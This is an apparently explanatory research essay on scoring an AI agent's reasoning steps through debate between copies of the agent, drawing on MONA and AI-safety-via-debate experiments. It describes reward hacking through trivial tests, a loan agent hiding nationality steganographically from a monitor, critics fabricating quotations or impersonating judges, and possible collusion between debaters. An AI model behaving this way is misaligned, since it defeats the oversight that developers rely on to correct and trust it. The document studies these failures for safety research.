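# Debate between copies of an AI agent as a judge of its reasoning steps, and the risk that the copies collude

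## Reasoning in steps, reward for each step, and debate between models

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard problem, and its developers can train it by scoring each step of that reasoning instead of scoring only the answer. One proposal is to get these scores from a debate. One copy of the model argues that a step is good, another copy argues that it is bad, and a judge, who may be a person or a third copy, reads the exchange and decides. The verdict becomes the step's score. The proposal combines two lines of work in AI safety, one on rewarding steps and one on debate between models. However, two copies of the same model might collude instead of challenging each other. Nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement yet, though researchers have tested several of its parts.

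### Chains of thought and the rewards that shape them

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before it answers. Asked how many minutes are between 9:50 and 11:15, a model can write that 9:50 to 10:50 is 60 minutes and 10:50 to 11:15 is 25, and then answer 85. Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so a long chain lets it carry out a computation too long to do in one go. Each step in a chain may be a line of reasoning, a block of text or, if the model also acts on a computer, a click or a command. A model that solves tasks through such a sequence of steps is an agent.

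Developers shape these chains largely through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives its behaviour a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When an attempt has several steps, the standard algorithms credit each step with its own reward plus the rewards from later steps. In a task with two steps and rewards r₁ and r₂, the algorithm reinforces first steps that raise the sum r₁ + r₂, even if the first step gets no reward itself but leads to a well-rewarded second one. Crediting steps for later rewards leads agents to behave as if they planned ahead, and it accounts for most of the power of reinforcement learning.

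An outcome reward scores only the end of an attempt, by checking whether the answer matches the key or whether the program runs. This takes little effort when an answer key exists, but it doesn't show which step in a long chain went wrong, and a chain that reaches the right answer through faulty steps gets full marks. A process reward scores the steps themselves. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on school mathematics, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did so on harder problems. In both projects, people marked individual steps of worked solutions, and the researchers used those marks to train a model, called a process reward model, to score new steps.

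Any of these scores can be wrong, and training can teach an agent to exploit the errors. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score this way instead of doing the task well. Suppose a grader runs a coding agent's program on five known inputs. The agent can write a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected outputs, which is a hack within a single step. Other hacks need several steps. An agent that writes the tests and then the code that must pass them can make the tests easy, and someone who looks at either step alone may see little wrong.

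### MONA: approval for each step, and nothing from later steps

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which targets hacks that stretch over several steps. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with Lindner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described MONA as optimising actions "against a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

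The optimisation is myopic, meaning that no reward flows back from later steps to earlier ones. In the two-step task above, the algorithm reinforces the first step based only on r₁. With an ordinary r₁, this would produce an agent that never prepares for later steps. The overseer, a person or a model, therefore has to set r₁ according to how good the first step looks for the future. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explained the paper in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research. They call this score "approval", a term they take from Paul Christiano's earlier proposals for approval-directed agents.

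Unlike with ordinary reward, the overseer must give approval without checking what the step actually led to. The overseer may listen to the agent's own explanation of the step, run a large forecasting exercise, spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences or ask another language model for its assessment. The overseer may not use a step score reverse-engineered from outcomes, because that would bring back the influence of outcomes that the myopic half of the method removed. MONA also differs from process reward alone, which lets a developer score every step and still use the scores for later steps to reinforce earlier ones. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, said its primary focus was preventing this.

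The case for the method depends on two assumptions, which Farquhar and colleagues state. The first is that a single step is easier to evaluate than a long plan, because it gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, while an agent following a long plan can use the early steps to reach situations that no human has experienced. The second is that a hack within one step does less harm, because developers can choose a step size that limits its possible impact, and an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has less incentive to gather resources or influence. Both assumptions are plausible for a step the size of a paragraph. They become less plausible as steps get larger, and developers who want a useful agent have reasons to use larger steps.

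Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the coding task, the agent first turns a plain-language description into test cases and then writes code that has to pass them. In the first step, it earns reward for tests that are correct and valid, but not for tests that cover the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that wrote trivial tests and then trivial code to satisfy them. That agent earned more training reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent learned to write good tests, even when its training included episodes with trivial ones. For supervision by copies of an agent, it matters that the overseer in this task was in effect stronger than the agent. The researchers had instructed the agent to program badly, to leave room for improvement, and gave the overseer no such instruction.

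The loan task tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The agent reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts repayment perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it in only 70% of cases. A strong language model reads the summary and penalises any mention of nationality, with smaller penalties for remarks that only let a reader infer it. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got past this monitor and still decided almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality. The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality in the applications, which made performance fall sharply. The agent had learned steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. The MONA agent, trained with the same rewards, reached about 70%, close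 to the best an agent can do without nationality.

The result is clean because the two agents differed only in whether the second step's reward could flow back to the first. When it can't, the agent has nothing to gain from a coded summary. The researchers also built the task to make this result visible. One of them wrote in the discussion under *MONA* that they had first tried more realistic settings, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. How well MONA would work on tasks that nobody had chosen because they could be hacked remained an open question.

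The third setting is a small grid world based on a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. A simulated robot pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches, and by blocking the camera it can collect more reward than its designers intended. This setting allowed experiments with long sequences of steps and different optimisation horizons, meaning how far ahead the optimisation looked. A longer horizon somewhat improved performance but somewhat reduced safety, though according to the paper the relation becomes complicated as soon as the horizon exceeds one step.

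The MONA paper acknowledges that its method does not prevent hacking within a single step, since the agent still has every incentive to make its current step look as good as possible to the overseer. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a function that handled each test case separately in a long chain of if-else statements, although a penalty on overlong functions ultimately made this a poor strategy. MONA also does not guarantee that the agent won't hack across several steps. Each step on the path to a serious hack might happen to be the one that looks best to the overseer, or an agent with its own aims might choose a step that constrains its later behaviour. The paper also expects a MONA agent to score lower than an ordinary agent on any measure used as the reward, because ordinary training maximises that measure and MONA does not.

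All of this depends heavily on the approval. If the overseer cannot tell which steps are promising, the agent is safe but useless. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a later reproduction of the grid world, gives a first idea of how large that problem may be. It replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned one. In small pilot runs, the best version showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The low figure is more consistent with an agent that had learned too little than with one that had found a new hack. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from a toy world and a reduced budget. They do suggest that good approval is harder to get than one would expect from the original experiments, where steps were easy to score.

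### Debate as a way to judge what one could not judge alone

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, addresses the problem of an overseer who knows less than the system under review. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

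"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but once a debater has raised it, the traveller can weigh that one point without surveying every possible destination.

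Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. A false answer needs supporting claims, some of which must also be false, and an opponent who knows as much as the liar can point the judge to the weakest of them. If this holds, honesty is the best strategy for winning, and a judge weaker than both debaters can still reach the right verdict. Theorems about idealised debates come close to proving this, but they assume sufficiently able debaters and describe the best possible play, which may differ from the play that training produces.

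Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters, one arguing for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier named the digit correctly in 59.4% of cases when it saw random pixels and in 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The experiment is weak evidence about verbal debate, because its debaters could not misreport a pixel, while debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

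### A proposal in a comment thread

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, combined the two lines of research in the first comment under the MONA post. He asked what MONA would look like for a general-purpose agent that operates a computer, and sketched an answer. The agent would take something like a trillion small actions. For each action, three models would spend 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) debating how good it was in its context, with one model arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging. None of them would see what the action led to. The judge's evaluation would be the agent's reward.

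This kind of debate fits the definition of approval because the verdict is based on arguments about the future, not on the result. Kokotajlo asked whether training would simply teach the agent to hack the judges, with actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing in the real world. He guessed at two possible solutions. The problem might disappear above a certain level of ability, or the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they would improve as the agent did.

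Shah doubted that such an agent needed a debate. He took the sketch to describe a fairly weak system, below human level, and saw little reason to expect it to hack its judge. An overseer would sometimes approve a wrong action, such as clicking on the menu when the agent was trying to book a table at a restaurant. The agent should then try to go back, and the overseer, who sees the history, should approve that and is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. A human, or perhaps a single language model, could oversee it. Shah also advised using much larger steps if each action was only a click, and letting the overseer see the immediate result of each one, which should prevent many silly errors. Showing the overseer these results relaxes the rule against looking at consequences, but only by one step.

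His reply covers only agents whose steps an ordinary overseer can follow. A harder case is an agent at or somewhat above human level whose chain of thought is too long for any person to read. Another commenter discussed this case in the same discussion under *MONA*. After the release of o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, this commenter had independently arrived at a similar scheme for models that reason over many steps, including a debate about the merit of each step. The commenter wrote that it would likely make sense for the debaters and the judge to be instances of the agent itself, "unless we're worried this would lead to them colluding".

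The debaters would be colluding if they held back arguments that could have won them the debate in order to serve a shared aim. The commenter did not pursue this worry. Under the scheme, a person would stay involved throughout training, and the judge would learn to imitate that person's verdicts. The commenter said the scheme depends on the person and the debating models together not being too easy to fool, and thought this a fairly safe assumption for agents that are not superhuman and whose chains of reasoning are shorter than a million tokens. With a more capable agent or a longer chain, the person might become so confused that the verdicts would have nothing to do with whether the task gets done. The commenter still preferred the scheme to outcome reward, arguing that an agent can more easily fool a person about the end result of a task lasting weeks than about one step of it.

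## How a debate can score one reasoning step

Kokotajlo's sketch and the comment that followed it left most of the debate's rules open. A starting point is the game defined in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The game is zero-sum, so one debater can gain only what the other loses. When an agent must take each action before it can work out the next, Irving and colleagues call for "one debate per action". Step-level debate is that variant, if a line of reasoning can count as an action.

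### What each player sees

Before debating a step, the proposer and the critic read the problem, the agent's earlier steps and the step itself. The judge reads them too if the chain is short enough. For the verdict to count as approval, nobody in the debate may see later steps, the final answer or anything that happened because of the step.

The debaters must not produce such results themselves either. A variant of the loan task in *MONA* shows why. A frozen model, one that training no longer changes, made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval score. The agent quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed it. If a debater carried the task through to the end and reported the result, the agent could learn to influence its score in the same way. For an agent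 that operates a computer, developers can enforce the rule by giving the debaters no access to the computer. The rule is harder to apply in mathematics, because working out what a step implies is much the same as continuing the solution. It probably matters less there, since a line of algebra has no effects in the outside world.

Scoring a step also requires deciding where it ends. *MONA* defines a step as ending at either a reward or a response from the environment that the agent could react to. A click on a website ends a step when the website responds. A chain of thought gets no response while the model is writing it, so the developer divides it into steps by choosing where to award a score, for example after every line or every thousand tokens.

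A human judge cannot read an entire chain of several hundred thousand tokens. Irving and colleagues considered the same problem for questions about material too large to show to a person, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, and proposed letting the debaters reveal small parts of it. In an example from the commenter who suggested step-level debate for long chains, a debater could object that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. The judge would then need to compare only those two sentences.

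This works only if the debaters cannot falsify what they reveal, so software should fetch each quoted passage from the record. Experience supports the precaution. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic in front of a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely fabricated quotations. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.)

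### Turns and word limits

In that work, done at Google DeepMind, one model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems while playing two roles, Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Each debate covered a whole solution, but most of the rules would work just as well for a single step.

Kenton and colleagues compared three formats: Alice's solution alone, the solution followed by Bob's critique, and both of these followed by a rebuttal from Alice. Before each turn, the player wrote out its reasoning in text that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. In a step-level debate, the debaters can still reason privately, but the agent's own chain of thought can't be hidden because it is what they are debating.

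The researchers first allowed critiques of any length, but Bob's texts grew substantially and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for any excess. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

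Whether the proposer needs a rebuttal depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal gave no advantage with their ordinary judge. When they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to under fifty words, the rebuttal made its verdicts more reliable and led to more accurate solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, without any training. Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single critique gave most of the benefit of debate.

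Debate helped in only three of the five pairings of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairings, this pattern is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, but developers can test for both conditions before they pay for a debate about every step.

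### From votes to reward

To turn the judge's verdict into a number, the developer can run the judge n times on the same debate and count the k runs that approve the step. The share of approving votes is r = k/n. The proposer receives r, the critic receives 1 − r, and the agent receives r for having written the step. Kenton and colleagues used this rule with eight votes, where six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each reward would turn it into the zero-sum game of 2018 without changing anyone's best strategy.

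Averaging over votes reduces the effect of chance. If the judge approves a step half the time, a single vote scores it 0 or 1 at random, while the average of eight independent votes typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.18. Averaging does not correct a misconception that affects every vote.

The agent's reward for a step does not include the verdicts on later steps, so the agent earns nothing extra for taking a step that would mislead the judge in a later debate.

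If the agent, the proposer and the critic share weights, all of these rewards update the same parameters. The critic's gain and the proposer's loss do not cancel out, because each reward applies to the text written in the role that earned it. When a critique succeeds, the model becomes more likely to write such critiques when prompted as the critic and less likely to write the refuted step when solving a problem.

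In an invented example, an agent must find every x for which x² = 3x, and its next step is "divide by x, so x = 3". Without a critic, the step gets six approving votes out of eight, so r = 0.75. The critic then points out that x = 0 is also a solution, which dividing by x discarded. The judge can check this, since 0² = 3 × 0. The step now gets only two approving votes out of eight, so the agent and the proposer get 0.25 each, and the critic gets 0.75.

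An outcome reward would also have penalized the mistake, since the final answer is missing a solution, but the debate penalizes only the faulty line. The rebuttal lets the proposer answer an invalid objection. If the problem had asked only for positive solutions, the proposer could have pointed that out, and the critic's objection would no longer have applied.

The same scoring also rewards the critic for taking votes away from good steps. Suppose the agent had written x(x − 3) = 0 and all eight votes approved. An honest critic would raise no objection and earn 0. If it instead complained that the problem doesn't specify whether x is a real number, and two votes changed, it would earn 0.25. Kenton and colleagues saw their critic learn to do this, including the objection about real and complex numbers. Such objections occasionally earned it a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority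 of votes. One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Late in training it rarely did, whichever prompt it had.

Elasky and colleagues used looser rules, under which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win, which seems fairer to a critic that finds nothing wrong. However, when Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, the results were similar to or worse than those from training with no critic. The constant-sum rule therefore has some experimental support, although it requires the judge to learn to discount the critic's objections.

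With that rule, debate made the judge harder to fool. When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The difference in peaks is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

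Judging single steps instead of whole answers might make the judge's work easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so their judge might have to solve the entire problem even after the critic had found a real error. A judge of one step can rule on the error itself, provided it has a standard for what makes a step good. But splitting the reasoning into steps can lower accuracy. In another test without a critic, the researchers made Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, though the solution still received a single verdict. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the format. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the model's capacity from the mathematics.

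### Choosing between two candidate steps

In a comparison debate, the judge chooses between two next steps instead of approving or rejecting one. The agent produces both by continuing twice from the same point in its reasoning, and each debater defends one of them. If a share s of the votes goes to step A, A and its defender each receive a score of s, while step B and its defender each receive 1 − s.

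For the equation used earlier, step A is "divide by x, so x = 3" and step B is "x(x − 3) = 0". The defender of B argues that B keeps both solutions while A loses x = 0. The defender of A can say little except that A is shorter. If one vote in eight goes to A, step A scores 0.125 and step B scores 0.875.

Here both debaters can write at the same time, since each already knows what it has to defend and attack. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran their debates this way because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. They also swapped the order of the two arguments. A developer who collects eight votes can show A first in four of them and B first in the others. A judge that always picks whichever comes first would then give both steps 0.5, which doesn't show which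 step is better but also doesn't push the agent in a wrong direction.

A step's score from a comparison depends on the step it is compared with. Dividing by x might win every vote against the absurd step "so x = 9", even though it loses the solution x = 0. The factored equation might get only half the votes against "x² − 3x = 0", even though it is correct. To put steps on one scale, developers commonly fit a score u to each option so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(uₐ − u_b)). A vote of seven to one then corresponds to a difference of ln 7, about 1.9, in the winner's favour. The comment that proposed the scheme specifies only that the final score should derive from the judge.

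When a debate compares two candidate steps, neither defender gains by pointing out an error that both steps contain, because the objection would hurt its own step as much as its rival's. Such shared errors should be fairly frequent, since both candidates come from the same agent. In a debate for and against a single step, the critic has no step to protect, so it gains by exposing the error.

Comparing two solutions also does not protect the judge by itself. In a preliminary experiment without debaters, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem. The solution it chose earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from accepting an incorrect one, but the model learned to hack this judge faster than the judge that saw one solution at a time, because the choice depended on more than correctness. It is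 unknown whether adding debaters would fix this.

### A training loop with a person in it

The commenter's scheme uses comparison debates. A person receives a problem, an intended solution, the agent's unfinished chain and two candidate next steps. Two debaters each argue for one of the steps until the person is convinced by one of them. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and the debaters learn to convince the judge model. An approval model learns from a score derived from the judge model and supplies the reward that trains the agent.

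| Component | What it reads | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | The problem, the chain so far and both candidate steps | The judge model's verdicts |
| Judge model | The same material and the debate | The person's choices |
| Approval model | The problem, the chain so far and one step | A score derived from the judge model |
| Agent | The problem and its own earlier steps | The approval model's score |

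The agent and the judge model train at the same time. As the agent improves and starts writing new kinds of steps, the person judges some of those too, and the judge model learns from the person's new choices. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, never updated their judge.

The intended solution gives the person a fixed reference that the debaters' arguments cannot change. Using it does not break the rule against looking at consequences, because someone can write it before the agent starts. But it limits the person to problems that somebody has already solved. On other problems, the judge model would have to apply what it had learned from the solved ones.

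Irving and colleagues proposed having a model do most of the judging in place of a person, because people have too little time to judge every debate. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can check how well the model imitates the person by having both judge the same debate.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues makes that check look more important. People and weaker language models judged the same kind of debate, in which two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve.

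Among the language models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges.

The human result is encouraging but modest. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and after the debate they were right only somewhat more often than chance. The language models had far less room to improve and weren't trained to imitate a person, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge trained this way would fail. But it shows that a model can respond to a debate differently from a person, even when it has more knowledge of the subject. A developer should therefore measure whether the judge model changes its answer in the same debates as the person does, as well as how often their final choices agree.

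Carro and colleagues got their best human results from groups of judges with weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A training loop could use such groups for its human choices, though each choice would take several people's time.

### What the debates cost

In Kokotajlo's sketch, the agent takes a trillion actions and writes 10 trillion tokens, about ten per action. At 10,000 tokens of debate per action, the debates would total 10¹² × 10⁴ = 10¹⁶ tokens, 1,000 times as many as the agent itself writes. This applies only to training, since a trained agent can act without debate.

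The ratio of debate to agent output is f × D / L, where f is the share of steps that go to debate, D is the length of a debate and L is the length of a step, both in tokens. In Kokotajlo's sketch this is 1 × 10,000 / 10, or 1,000. Debating fewer steps, shortening the debates or lengthening the steps would each lower the ratio.

The simplest way to use fewer debate tokens is to make each step larger. Shah suggested that one step might contain about 100 clicks. Steps would then be about 1,000 tokens long, and the debates would total 10¹⁴ tokens, ten times the agent's own output. With steps of 10,000 tokens, the debates would total the same number of tokens as the agent's output, if each debate did not get longer too. But larger steps leave more room for hacks, so *MONA* recommends choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and staying safely below the size at which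 one step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, that might be a short step, and the reduction in debate tokens would be small.

Shorter debates also help. If one critique gives most of the benefit, as Elasky and colleagues found, the developer can skip the later rounds. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a system for rating the safety of model responses that ends a debate early when both sides give similar ratings or begin to repeat themselves. In training with constant-sum payoffs, the critic has no reason to agree, so the agreement rule would seldom end a debate early, though the repetition rule still could.

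The judge may use more compute than the debaters. In the runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' judge wrote about 3,000 words per verdict early in training. Eight such verdicts come to about 24,000 words, compared with 100 for a critique. Every player also needs to read the chain so far, which takes more compute, though software can store the processed text and reuse it for the next step.

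Developers can also hold debates on only some of the steps. If each step is 1,000 tokens long and the copies debate one step in a hundred, the debates would total 10¹² tokens, a tenth of the agent's own output. Under myopic training, the agent learns nothing from a step without a score, so it would learn from far fewer steps. Those steps would still be a fair sample if the developer picked them at random after the agent had written them. Picking the steps that look most doubtful would make better use of each debate. But if the other steps received a default score without a debate, this would also reward the agent for making bad steps look unremarkable.

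The approval model in the commenter's scheme saves the most because it scores new steps without a debate. It learns to predict what the judge would decide after a debate, so in effect it has to learn which steps a critic could refute. Given "divide by x, so x = 3", for example, it should return a score near 0.25 even though no critic has mentioned x = 0.

But with the critic gone, nobody points out the approval model's own mistakes, and an agent trained on its scores may find them. Learned approval can also be safe but nearly useless, as it was in the toy world of *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, which suggests that the approval model would need regular updates. Developers would then have to keep holding debates about the agent's newest steps, especially those the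 approval model scores highly. It is not yet known how many debates they would need.

Debate also slows training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, it took longer to reach its peak accuracy because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and because only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Separate weights for Alice and Bob would have kept the two roles from interfering with each other's learning but doubled the memory needed.

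## What makes a step good, and what grading does to the reasoning

A judge who approves a step may mean that it is correct, that it helps towards the answer, or that a person can follow it. For the equation x² = 3x, the step "x(x − 3) = 0" has all three qualities. The step "so x is √(3x) or −√(3x)" is correct and easy to follow, but it doesn't help solve the equation. The step "x(x − 3) = 0, so x = 0 or x = −3" contains an error but brings the agent close to the answer. Factoring was the idea it needed, and substituting −3 into the equation immediately reveals the mistake. The rules of a debate have to specify which quality counts, because that determines which arguments can win.

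Approval in *MONA* measures how useful a step is. The paper's formula adds approval to an immediate reward for the step, and a developer could use that reward to score correctness. The commenter who proposed step-level debate for long chains added a third criterion, whether people can understand the step. Under that proposal, people who compare steps should prefer many steps that each make sense over one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct and reaches the same conclusion.

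### Four hard cases

| Step | Correct? | Useful? | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step that leads closer to the answer | No | Yes | Usually |
| A correct leap that nobody can follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| A restatement of something from 50,000 tokens earlier | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| A retreat from a dead end | Yes, if the path really was one | Yes | Yes |

The commenter expected that debaters would sometimes defend a wrong step by arguing that it brings the agent closer to the answer. That argument can be sound if only usefulness counts, but it relies on the agent noticing the error later, and the judge isn't allowed to look ahead and check. An agent can often avoid the problem by stating its assumption. "Ignoring air resistance, the ball lands after two seconds" can be true when "the ball lands after two seconds" is false, and both are equally useful as a first estimate.

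The best-known example of a correct leap is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. *MONA* concedes that its method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this limitation would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring step that people can't understand could be a discovery or a hack, and they may be unable to tell which.

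Debate reduces this problem because the proposer can explain the leap. But the explanation is then in the debate, so the chain itself is still hard to follow. Preferring understandable steps puts the explanation in the chain, which makes the chain longer and requires more debates.

If a step only restates an earlier one, a critic can show this by quoting the earlier sentence. The proposer may still be able to defend the step, since repeating a result just before using it can help in a very long chain of reasoning.

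If the judge scores each step by how much it changes the agent's chance of solving the problem, the agent gets credit for going back after a wrong turn, which would otherwise look like lost progress. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance, takes a wrong turn that lowers it to 20%, and then goes back. The wrong turn should score −40 points and going back should score +40. If the judge misses the wrong turn and scores it 0, the agent gains 40 points from the detour. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach an agent to take such detours on purpose. Myopic training removes that incentive because it reinforces each step only with that step's own score, so the reward for going back cannot reinforce the wrong turn.

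### Why outcomes must stay out of approval

Developers can measure a step's usefulness without debate. They take an unfinished solution that ends with that step, let a model finish it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed after "x(x − 3) = 0" and only one of eight after "divide by x, so x = 3", the steps score 0.875 and 0.125. *Math-Shepherd*, a 2024 paper by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, labels steps this way, which avoids the need to mark them by hand.

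*MONA* rules out such labels, because approval must not depend on what the agent's step led to. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would earn more reward. The paper proves that a MONA agent taking a step has this incentive only for its current state and the rewards for that step, while an ordinary agent also has it for every later state and reward. The proof relies on a diagram in which later events don't influence the current reward, but they do influence it when developers label steps by counting successful completions.

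If a different model finishes the task, the agent has no reason to coordinate with its own future self, but it can still coordinate with the other model. This happened in the loan variant described earlier, where a frozen model inferred the applicant's nationality from the tone of the summary. If all eight completions succeed by reading a hidden code, the step that contains the code gets a perfect score.

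A debate that only predicts success could have the same weakness. *MONA* imagines an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the loan agent will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward without having to explain why. A critic would gain from revealing the code only if the judge counts a hidden code against the step. If the judge only asks whether the agent will get a high final score, revealing the code helps the proposer. The judge therefore has to ask whether the step helps for reasons the judge can understand and accept.

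The paper lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer approves a step if it would help the overseer finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulation, and scores the result.
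5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Step-level debate fits the third description, with the debaters as the more capable predictors. Counting completions is closest to the fifth. Simulating completions is harmless for a mathematics problem, but the resulting score still rewards any step that works, whether or not anyone can explain why.

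Nobody has yet measured how quickly safety declines along this list in a realistic setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* began this work in a toy environment, with a reward built from two models trained on recorded attempts. One predicted how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the reward was the difference. The second model needs examples already identified as hacks, which are not available in the cases MONA is meant for, because nobody can recognise the hacks there.

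### What one recent grader labels

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label every step of a mathematical solution. The labels show which distinctions a developer can ask a grader to make today.

| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Makes real progress towards the solution | None |
| Mechanical | Correct routine work, such as expanding a product | 0.05 |
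| Redundant | Repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Needlessly abandons reasoning that was correct | 0.25 |
| Error | Contains invalid reasoning, even if the final answer is right | 0.40 |

If the final answer is wrong, the whole solution scores 0. Otherwise its score is

S × (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)).

S is the share of useful steps, and N is the number of steps. The shares of mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps are m, d, v and e.

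A correct solution with ten steps, of which six are useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one an error, scores 0.254. Replacing the error with a correct mechanical step would raise the score only to 0.263, and replacing it with a useful step would raise it to 0.309. Deleting the two mechanical steps and keeping the error would raise it to 0.331. Once the final answer is right, the score depends far more on the proportion of useful steps than on whether each step is correct.

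The labels handle some hard cases well. A restatement is redundant, and abandoning a line of reasoning counts as a reversion only if that reasoning was correct, but the grader must work out whether it was. When evaluating trained models, Liu and colleagues prompted the grader to look for words such as "wait" and "actually", which also appear in necessary corrections. A wrong step that leads closer to the answer is an error. A correct leap that nobody can follow would probably count as useful, since no label covers understandability, and the formula gives the model an incentive to leave out routine steps that a reader might need.

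That incentive did not visibly harm the solutions. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and found those from SCOPE-RL clearer than those from ordinary outcome training in 65.5% of cases. The step labels mainly made solutions shorter. On one training set, an earlier stage that rewarded correct answers to sub-questions raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 65.9%. Adding the step labels then raised it to 66.4% and cut the average solution from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens.

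During training, the grader reads the complete solution and the correct final answer, and the formula produces one reward for the whole solution, so these scores are not approval in MONA's sense. Debaters could use the five labels in their arguments, but the judge would have to apply them without seeing later steps.

### How grading can make the chain of thought less honest

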